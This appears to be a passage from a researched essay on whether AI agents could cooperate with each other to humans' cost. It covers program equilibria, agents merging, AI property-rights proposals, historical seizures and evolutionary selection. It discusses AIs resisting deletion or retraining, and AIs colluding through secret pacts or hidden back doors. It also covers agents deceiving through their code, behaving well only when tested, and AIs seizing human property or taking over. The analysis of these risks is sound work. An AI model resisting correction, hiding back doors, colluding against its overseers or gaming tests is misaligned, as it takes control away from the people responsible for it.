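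Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that delivers without simulating in a small share of cases, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies what it does. Two such programs always deliver to each other, after about 20 nested simulations on average. A program that always cheats earns only 1.2 on average against one of them, so it isn't worth submitting. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

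### Seeing only part of the code

Most real agents won't show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only an imperfect signal about which of eight programs it faced. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the program's uncertainty about its partner's identity that the signal removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

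When the programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where higher-earning programs spread, every population ended up there. The transparency needed for cooperation was at most 0.14 when programs required only 50% confidence, and cooperation needed full transparency when they required certainty. The exact numbers depend on the choice of programs. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but cooperation appears at high transparency whether or not that assumption holds.

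Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result about what the signal reveals. Suppose each agent can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner. Then the outcomes that programs can sustain are just the equilibria of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect. Even thousands of tests by the partner may not rule out such a replacement, because an agent could behave well whenever it recognises a test and cheat otherwise. They compare the result to Holmström's finding about which signals are worth using in a contract.

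### Language models as readers

Proving facts about another program is laborious, but an AI agent might manage with a good guess. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that infer what an opponent's code means without a formal proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's now old o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and class names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

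That would be accurate enough for the swap. Suppose A delivers only if its model predicts that B will deliver, and the model is right 88% of the time. If B always delivers, it gets 3 × 0.88, or 2.64, on average. If B always cheats, it gets 5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88, or 1.48. B does better by delivering as long as A's model is wrong less than about 29% of the time. But a cheat's program would be written to fool a reader, unlike the test programs.

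A further experiment included such attempts, using agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2. The agents wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, they read their opponent's previous program and rewrote their own. The researchers told some agents to mislead opponents through their code where this helped, but these agents did not score much better than their opponents. This is encouraging. However, both sides used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a weaker model would fare when reading the code of a more capable deceiver.

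A short program can govern a single deal in this way, but the agent that wrote it remains free to do anything the program doesn't cover, such as stealing the dataset the following week.

### Merging two goals

Two agents can bind themselves more drastically by merging into one. A and B hand everything they control to a single agent that maximises *w*·*u*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)·*u*<sub>B</sub>. Here *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome serves each original goal, and *w* is the weight on A's goal, between 0 and 1. A and B can't break the deal later, because they no longer exist separately. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to use a weighted sum. If two parties have the same beliefs, any policy that can't be made better for one without being made worse for the other maximises a sum of this form.

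The parties still have to agree on *w*. Suppose A and B have 100 computers between them but use 30 to guard against each other, leaving 45 for A's goal and 25 for B's. Suppose also that each doubling of its computers is worth the same to either agent. If the merged agent devotes *x* computers to A's goal and the rest to B's, one more computer is worth *w*/*x* on A's goal and (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*) on B's. The merged agent does best when these values are equal, which happens at *x* = 100*w*, so A's goal gets a share *w* of the computers.

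A gains from merging if *w* is above 0.45, and B gains if *w* is below 0.75. If they share the 30 freed computers equally, *w* is 0.6, but A wants a higher weight and B a lower one. If A could convince B that it would keep 55 computers without a merger, an equal division of the gains would raise *w* to 0.65. Each agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Merging solves the problem of keeping a deal, but private information can still prevent the agents from reaching a deal, just as it can cause wars.

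A weight can also be too crude to produce the division the agents want. If every extra computer were worth the same to both agents, the merged agent would devote all 100 to A's goal whenever *w* was above 0.5, and none whenever it was below. To get a 60–40 division, the agents would have to specify it in the deal.

### When the two disagree about the facts

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that giving each party's wishes a fixed weight is not the best arrangement when the parties have different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With fixed weights, the robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it equally if her weight is between the two.

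Nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer a rule that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, so by their own estimates each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from half a cake.

To produce this rule, the robot has to update each person's weight, multiplying it by the probability that the person gave to what the robot then sees. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 90% and 10% of the total. Alice now has more than 2/3 of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake.

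Influence therefore shifts, sometimes quickly, to whoever predicts better. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights in the computer example. If each day A gives a 60% probability to what actually happens and B gives it 50%, A's weight grows by a fifth relative to B's every day. After 20 days, about 97% of the computers go to A's goal. A human who merged interests with a slightly better forecaster could lose nearly all influence, under terms that had looked attractive at the start.

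Critch (2017) presents an earlier version of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and stresses that it assumes both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A human who recognised the AI as the better forecaster could adopt its forecasts, and the weights would then stay fixed.

### Why merging might make law unnecessary

Hanson hopes that AIs will protect human property because they need the same law among themselves. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in a 2019 post that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace with one another, so preserving human law for their use would probably be futile. Wei Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it can't easily merge with one that does not. If merging brings a large advantage, controllable AIs might lose out to the others.

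A second post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019), describes how the same concentration of power could arise without merging. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what humans can. Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of staff. Ten employees form 45 pairs whose aims might conflict, while a hundred form 4,950. Copies of one AGI that all served the chief executive would have no conflicting aims. They would not need to monitor or bargain with each other, and could ask each other for any information they needed. Firms could then grow far beyond their present size.

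Wei Dai saw no efficiency reason to stop copies of one AGI from running the whole economy. A country might therefore put all its productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused to. That AGI might be perfectly aligned with a single leader, leaving everyone else at the leader's mercy.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found much of this argument compelling but objected that copies with the same values may still know different things, and that explaining a large plan to every part of an organisation takes a lot of effort. In his experience of big companies, the problem was that the plan was too complex to understand, not that his aims conflicted with it. He also expected competition law to keep stopping firms from gaining too much power, so he saw a government that its people no longer controlled as the greater danger.

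Wei Dai replied that a giant firm could run its divisions like separate companies and intervene only where coordination was worthwhile. Countries with strong laws against concentration might survive, but would fall behind and lose influence. Wei Dai also cautioned against such forecasts, since many intellectuals had once believed on theoretical grounds that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

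Yudkowsky expects that in a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, the superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, even if all twenty had different goals. One of his reasons is that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. This could happen without hostility, as with the strict program, which cheats any partner whose cooperation it can't verify. Humans could ask an AI to read the code for them, but they would first need to know that this AI was on their side.

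### What stands in the way

Hanson replied to Wei Dai that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors matter. Wei Dai could not find where Hanson had listed those factors, and asked for them but got no answer. But the point has some support, since the two copies of GPT-3.5 with different traffic rules got in each other's way despite having the same aim. Merged agents would avoid conflict over goals, but they would still have to share information and divide up work.

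Matthew Barnett replies that the ability to coordinate grows by degrees, so power would concentrate gradually among AIs, and people could see the harm coming and pull back. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only somewhat better than humans do. At that point, AIs with different goals would still need law, compromise and trade. He would leave our smarter descendants to deal with the danger of a perfectly united coalition.

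Gradual change helps only if people act on the warnings, and the slow response to climate change shows that they may not. Barnett's argument is also mostly about the period before the handover, but Hanson's retirees need protection afterwards, when they could no longer pull back if AIs learned to merge.

Merging also requires each agent to know what the other wants. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their toy programs and such networks. Developers combine models by averaging those numbers, but Barnett doubts that this reliably produces an agent with an agreed mix of goals. Wei Dai answers that AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that AIs built to make this easy would outcompete the rest.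 This would require such AIs to be nearly as capable as the others.

Owners have good reasons to stop outsiders from reading their agents. If a buyer's agent is willing to pay up to $100, a seller who can read it will ask for $100. A rival with access to a model's weights could also copy it. Owners would still want to inspect their own agents, and any method that let AIs verify each other's intentions should help them do so. If one AI can check that another will keep a secret pact, a human with the same tools might discover the pact. This is less reassuring if only a superintelligence can use the tools.

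Instead of reading each other's networks, two AIs could build a new agent together, inspect every step, and then hand it their resources. But either builder might hide a back door, such as a behaviour that appears only after a secret signal. This is the undetectable change that ruins cooperation in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues. In the computer example with *w* at 0.6, an honest merger would raise B's share from 25 computers to 40. If a back door would leave B with only one computer, B should refuse to merge if it puts the chance of a back door above about 13%.

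Even two honest builders would have to make sure that the new agent pursued the goal they had agreed on, and human developers have not solved that problem for their own systems. The builders could reduce the risk by giving the new agent only enough power to enforce particular agreements. They would then remain separate agents with separate goals, and would still need rules for everything those agreements didn't cover.

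## Property rights for AIs: the models and the historical cases

AI agents that remain separate need rules about who owns what. Under current law they own nothing, because an AI system is the property of whoever made it. Two proposals would change this to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that they gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi expects AIs that own property to defend everyone's property, for fear of losing their own. Only the first argument depends on humans having something to sell.

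### Why both sides attack under present law

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that humans can't reliably control but that would face a real risk in a war with humans. Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the first AI, and the AI will want to resist because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, so the AI has reason to treat them all as opponents. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

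The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently, since anything less invites a counterattack. An attack by humans includes shutting AIs down and retraining them. The table lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

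This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on assuming that a surprise attack yields more than peace, and that a side under attack does better by attacking too than by staying peaceful. If defence were so strong that a side caught by surprise still kept 1,500, attacking would no longer be the better response to an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

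Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only a little. Suppose humans respect that right but still make AIs work for them, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would be impossible, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone, and there would be only 3,999 to share. AIs would also find the right hard to believe in, since humans would lose from every improvement in the AIs' treatment.

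### Many small trades

Humans and AIs can't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would need a right to own property, or the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time. It would also need a right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could force it to work by threatening to damage it.

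In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from each such trade, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack happens only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so an agent that expects at least that many does better to trade than to attack.

Rights still don't guarantee peace, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better to attack as well. They turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides may trade or both may fight. The more both sides stand to earn from trade, the less sure an AI needs to be that humans will trade too. If each side stands to earn 5,001 in total, an AI should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that humans will. At 6,000, it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while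 AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. By giving up profits they could have taken by force, humans would show that they meant to trade.

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only of very patient agents. If an agent values each trade at δ times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) to it, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that trades once a day and discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would attack. So would a perfectly patient agent with a 0.1% chance of being replaced after each trade, unless it cared how well its successor did. If each trade were worth 300 instead of 3, a δ above 0.94 would be enough.

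The model also fixes the total payoff from a surprise attack at 5,000, no matter when the attack happens. A real attacker might keep what it had already earned from trade and also seize what humans had earned. Trade would then increase the payoff from attacking over time, and only the gains expected from future trade would be a reason not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies could expect to remain useful to one another, but humans can't assume they will remain useful to AIs.

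### What humans could still sell

Human work could keep some value even if AIs became better at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI with the goal of finding as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to maintain its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot couldn't be used to search for primes.

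This works only if humans don't need the resource the AI is short of. Humans can live without AI chips, but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself if that took less energy than a human consumes. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have reason to take the power supply and let humans starve. Like Hanson's horses, humans could still do useful work, but it would be worth less than their upkeep.

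AIs could also use their earnings to become strong enough to do without humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons, could improve themselves only under human oversight, and would have to record how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people.

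Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs of middling power would attack soon if they had no rights, so granting them rights could at worst delay the war. But a delay could do great harm, because humans who might have won the early war would have no chance in the later one. If humans expected this, they would have a reason to revoke the rights while they still could, which is the problem of shifting power that Powell describes.

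### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His argument still applies when humans have nothing left to sell and live on what they own, like Hanson's retirees. He asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate the wealth of Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not win a war against them. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but Assadi thinks the main one is fear that one confiscation would lead to another and that people elsewhere would stop working and investing. Hanson and Grace also rely on the fear that confiscation would spread.

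On this view, secure property is a focal point that holds whether or not people like the owners or trade with them. It also doesn't depend on an innate human respect for property. Hunter-gatherers, for example, expect skilled hunters to share their kills, and may ridicule, expel or murder those who refuse. AIs could therefore come to rely on property without having human instincts.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objected that AIs could safely take the property of humans, who produced nothing, and leave that of working AIs alone. Assadi replied that useful AIs eventually become obsolete. A model that had saved for when better ones replaced it would not want a rule that the useless forfeit their savings. The best AIs might not fear such a rule, but they would still need the others' work. If the best did 60% of all work and lesser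 AIs did 40%, robbing humans might provoke the lesser ones to strike or demand higher pay.

Filan pointed out that the best AIs could respond by seizing weaker AIs' computers and running copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answered that the victims could destroy the computers first, and that an efficient economy would still need small, cheap models for simple tasks.

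Even a small risk of later losing everything can deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose humans own 2% of everything and AIs own the rest. If the AIs take the humans' share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI becomes about 2% richer. An AI that is indifferent to risk should refuse if the seizure raises its own chance of later losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. If humans owned half of everything, the chance would have to rise by more than 50 points. So Assadi's argument is much stronger for modest human savings than for a dominant human share.

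Assadi also expects property rights to improve alignment with humans. A company that had to pay its AIs wages could recover the cost of training them only if they chose to give the money back, so it would have a strong reason to build AIs that would choose to do so. Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably make its AIs want whatever it liked, so their property rights would hardly matter for safety. Assadi thinks the first AIs will be easy to align but later generations may drift from human wishes, and property rights would matter then. If alignment were hard from the start, companies would have little reason to build AIs that could keep their wages, so the policy would act as a partial pause on building them.

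### Three other places to draw the line

Respect for everyone's property is only one possible focal point. Assadi considers three alternatives that would leave humans out.

One possibility is that a single AI owns everything. An AI that could run the whole economy by itself would not need anyone else's trust. Assadi thinks this would require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether that can happen depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Assadi estimates from noisy evidence that there is about a 50% chance that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI. But he notes that AI developers were also using more chips and data in those years. With the chips fixed and all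 new data coming from the AIs themselves, he puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

Assadi also expects AIs to overtake humans gradually because their skills are uneven. His example, from around the start of 2026, was that the best models could beat most professional programmers in competitions but could not fully replace a junior developer. That example is now out of date, since AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Uneven skills can still slow the change, but less reliably than Assadi suggested.

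Another possibility is that only the best coordinators keep their property. If some AIs could make perfectly reliable agreements with one another, they would not need a precedent to know whom to trust. Assadi doubts that they could, because strategic secrets, unreadable neural networks and hidden back doors would get in the way, much as they would with merging. He also argues that skilled coordinators don't normally rob unskilled ones. Amazon has software and legal arrangements that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it leaves his property alone. However, the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control. The example would be closer to the AI case if companies like Amazon supplied all the judges and police.

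People do take what they want from animals, which coordinate even less well. Assadi, following Katja Grace, says this is because animals can't understand an offer, and that we would gladly pay ants to clean pipes if we could explain the job. In the AXRP interview, Filan replied that future AIs might have forms of agreement as far beyond us as contracts are beyond ants. Assadi answered that each party can still take part at whatever level it understands. This is plausible as long as the simpler kind of trade remains worthwhile, but people don't always keep older ways of doing business available for those who can't use the new ones.

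The last alternative is that only AIs keep their property, because they are AIs. Like Matthew Barnett, Assadi doubts that AIs would form a natural coalition, since very few of the ways to divide the world into groups lead to war. He expects mixed alliances of humans and AIs, and later alliances of some AIs against others. He thinks treating AIs as slaves is the surest way to make "AIs against humans" the obvious division.

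In the interview he estimated the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

### A law that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the opposing view in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't sure that there will be many AIs of similar ability. Even if there are, they argue, the AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Two AIs might agree on what each owns, and that neither will touch the other's things without a deal. They would not need to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight.

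Yudkowsky and Soares argue that other AIs wouldn't see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. They also expect AIs to check one another's trustworthiness by inspecting each other's minds, which humans couldn't do reliably.

They compare human ownership of an AI world to a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. One could predict that the mice would not be in charge for long, but not the day the human residents would take over or what government would follow.

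The central disagreement is over what an AI learns about its own safety when it sees another AI rob a human. The farmer's neighbours learn nothing about their own safety when hens lose their eggs, because they will never be in the hens' position. The older AIs in Assadi's model do learn something, because they expect to become as useless as the humans one day. If humans own 2% of everything, even a small change in the AIs' estimate of their own safety is enough to protect the humans. But AIs that can check one another's intentions directly may learn nothing from the robbery. Nor would an old model that could upgrade itself, or that cared only that its successors pursued the same goal, because it would never expect to be in the humans' position.

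The mouse city is a stronger argument against large human holdings than against small ones. The mice own most of the property and make all the decisions, so the residents gain a lot by changing the law. They would gain much less if the mice owned only one shed. But the hen owns hardly anything and still loses her eggs, so a small share protects its owner only if taking it would make someone else feel less safe.

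### When seizures damaged the wider economy

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants and banned private trade. Lenin predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year. Instead, Assadi said in the AXRP interview, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people. In 1921 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus grain again.

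A civil war was going on at the same time, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The case resembles a world of AIs in that the rulers had overwhelming force but still depended on other people's work. A general attack on property would similarly hurt AIs that relied on one another. But the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the food, who then had less reason to grow it. AIs that robbed retired humans would take from people who produced nothing, and could leave every producer's property alone.

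Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to that situation. The government, under American occupation, made landlords sell most of the land they rented out and resold it to the tenants who farmed it. Inflation soon made the landlords' payment almost worthless. Japan's economy then grew very quickly, with secure private property. The landlords remained citizens and kept their other rights, so they fared far better than expropriated humans might. Still, the case shows that a country can take a passive group's main asset without deterring everyone else from investing.

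A case from Portugal favours Assadi. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. The victims were a distinct minority, but foreign merchants could not recover money they had lent to a trader whom the Inquisition then imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The confiscations hurt these foreign lenders even if they had no reason to fear the Inquisition themselves. Similarly, AIs would have a more direct reason to protect human property if humans owed them money, or if both owned shares in the same companies. This protection would be weaker if whoever seized the property also took over the owners' debts.

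### When seizures stopped at a clear line

The removal of the Cherokee is harder for Assadi to explain. By his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. The Cherokee adopted such farming, along with a government modelled on that of the United States. But settlers kept moving onto their land, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the policy. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee west, and thousands died.

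Assadi calls taking the Cherokee's land irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and later wars became more costly. But that distrust came from other Native Americans, who had reason to think they were next. Georgia gave out the Cherokee land by lottery with ordinary legal titles, and white Georgians had no reason to think their own land would be taken. The Cherokee had treaties, useful skills and a court ruling in their favour, but the people who controlled the army did not see an attack on Cherokee property as a threat to their own. Even Jefferson's milder plan, which Assadi describes as a partly forced sale, would have taken most of the Cherokee's land.

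Unlike the settlers, AIs might have no racial hatred and no particular wish for the land humans live on. Humans would also start with far more than the Cherokee had, including control of the courts and the army. The case is therefore a warning about what happens after humans lose that control.

In Tasmania the gap in power was even larger. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost some technologies, though scholars dispute which. British settlers arrived in the early 1800s and killed many islanders in scattered fighting. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the majority died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend largely from women who lived with seal hunters on other islands.

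Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that served the interests of those who carried it out. The government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving Tasmanians to give themselves up, so Assadi goes too far when he says that negotiation was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. He argues more convincingly that the two peoples met suddenly and had never lived under the same law, whereas AIs are developing within human institutions. The Cherokee case shows that living alongside a stronger group under treaties may not be enough to protect a weaker one. In both cases the settlers' own property stayed secure, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

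The partition of Africa was a robbery by several powers that distrusted one another. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting a single African ruler. By 1914 they held nearly the whole continent apart from Ethiopia and Liberia. African Arguments, a website on African affairs, reports the view that the conference was a chaotic and opportunistic land grab rather than an orderly division. That makes the case more worrying for humans, because the powers only had to avoid fighting each other over each new piece of territory. They did not need shared values, perfect trust or a common plan. AIs that could neither merge nor read each other's code might also manage to avoid such fights.

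Germany later lost the colonies it had taken. Britain, France and others seized them during and after the First World War. But this happened some thirty years later, because of a war in Europe, and fear of such a loss had not stopped anyone in the 1880s. The main difference from the AI case is that African rulers did not own shares in European companies or property in European cities. Humans will own similar assets in the economy they share with AIs, at least at first, and taking them would mean breaking laws that the AIs themselves use.

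Assadi replies to cases like these that conquerors rarely take everything. Spain made the Aztec royal family into nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. When the Mongols conquered northern China, an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers rather than kill them and turn the fields into pasture. But these conquerors spared people whose work or help in governing they wanted. The Mongol example is therefore a good argument for Salib and Goldstein's trade model, but it gives little reason to expect that humans would be spared once they had no work left to tax.

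### Slavery and revolt

Slave revolts support another of Assadi's claims, that denying AIs rights would itself unite them against humans. During Spartacus's revolt against Rome, the rebels crucified a Roman prisoner. After Haiti won independence in 1804, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. He spared Polish soldiers who had defected to the rebels, so whether someone was treated as an enemy could still depend partly on conduct.

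Owners also had too little reason to prevent revolts. In 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in which more than 50 white people were killed. Assadi recounts in the AXRP interview that, in the debate that followed, someone compared slaveholding to farming tigers, which may pay the farmer but endangers all the neighbours. A company that keeps a resentful AI at work would take the profit and leave others to share the danger. Virginia's legislators nevertheless kept slavery and tightened their control over black people.

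Slavery in America lasted for more than two centuries in a society that protected free people's property well. Slaveholders did not conclude that they might lose their own rights next, because the law excluded people by race and they expected it to keep protecting them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it shows that a legal system can exclude a clearly marked group for a very long time.

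The comparison between enslaved people and AIs is weakest on motives. Enslaved people wanted freedom, and their owners could not retrain them to want something else. Developers might be able to build AIs that are content to work, and such AIs would have no reason to revolt. The comparison fits AIs better if they have strong goals of their own that their owners keep trying to erase.

Haiti also shows the danger of granting rights and then taking them back. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and many former slaves there fought on its side. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control of the colony and restored slavery elsewhere in the empire. His army lost the war that followed, and the massacre of 1804 came after. Humans who gave AIs property and later tried to confiscate it would be fighting opponents who had already seen humans break a promise.

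## Evolutionary models and simulations: does cooperation among AIs keep serving humans?

The models so far take the agents and their goals as given, but a population of AI agents changes as some multiply and others disappear. Suppose half the agents give half their income to humans and spend the rest on copying themselves, while the other half spend everything on copies. If all agents earn the same and each generation replaces the last, the ratio of givers to non-givers halves every generation. After ten generations, givers make up about 0.1% of the population. This can happen without any agent turning against humans, and the agents may be at peace with one another throughout.

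### Selection without intent

Selection requires that agents differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that some agents leave more copies than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created these conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, where 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their standing instructions. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how the market paid.

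In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in another market, which paid for any answer, right or wrong, but charged agents for each piece of text they wrote. The surviving instructions there included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Careful arithmetic takes more text, so charging for text selected against it. Rewording the instructions did not by itself cause the drop, because accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

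For now, people mostly decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that AIs multiplying without human supervision could be a grave danger, but says this is unlikely to happen soon. The arithmetic market shows that supervision also has to be good. Copying the most profitable agents was a kind of breeding too, and it produced agents that were cheap and nearly always wrong.

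### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices could restrain selection. In their model, firms own machines and decide how much electricity each one gets. The software in each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people, and every new machine runs a copy of the same software. In an efficient economy, each machine builds exactly one replacement and then makes only goods. But a copying error could create a few machines that build slightly more than one.

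If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for these rogue machines. Firms then have no reason to spend electricity on building them, and the machines die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, rogue machines get as much electricity as the others and multiply faster.

In the more realistic case, which lies in between, buyers see how many machines the seller's machine built, but with a random error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1. A normal machine then never shows a figure above 1.1, so any machine with a higher figure must be a rogue. Let *h* be the number of copies a rogue builds and *G*(*x*) the probability that the error is at most *x*. Even if buyers scrap all the copies whenever the figure is above 1.1, the rogue leaves on average at least *h* × *G*(1.1 − *h*) copies.

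Suppose also that the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that builds 1.1 copies is then detected half the time and leaves 0.55 copies on average. But a machine that builds 1.01 copies is detected only 0.5% of the time and leaves about 1.005, so its line doubles roughly every 140 generations. As the excess over one copy shrinks, the risk of detection falls faster than the gain. Ely and Szentes prove that if the signal is at all imperfect, the efficient economy is therefore unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines build only machines and people consume nothing, even though people own every machine and can unplug it.

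The proof works only if large errors are rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that built 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, and strict buyers could drive its line to extinction. The model also gives buyers only one noisy figure per machine. With a register that traced each AI to its origin, they could average the figures for hundreds of machines of the same line. The errors would then mostly cancel, and even a 1% excess would be visible. Finally, the result describes where the economy ends up, not how fast it gets there. With a doubling time of 140 generations, people would have a long time to notice and rewrite the software, but the model does not include this possibility.

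### The farming game

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang models a world in which AI agents do all the work and make all the decisions. Humans only write the principles the agents start with. After that, only the way the agents treat one another can protect humans.

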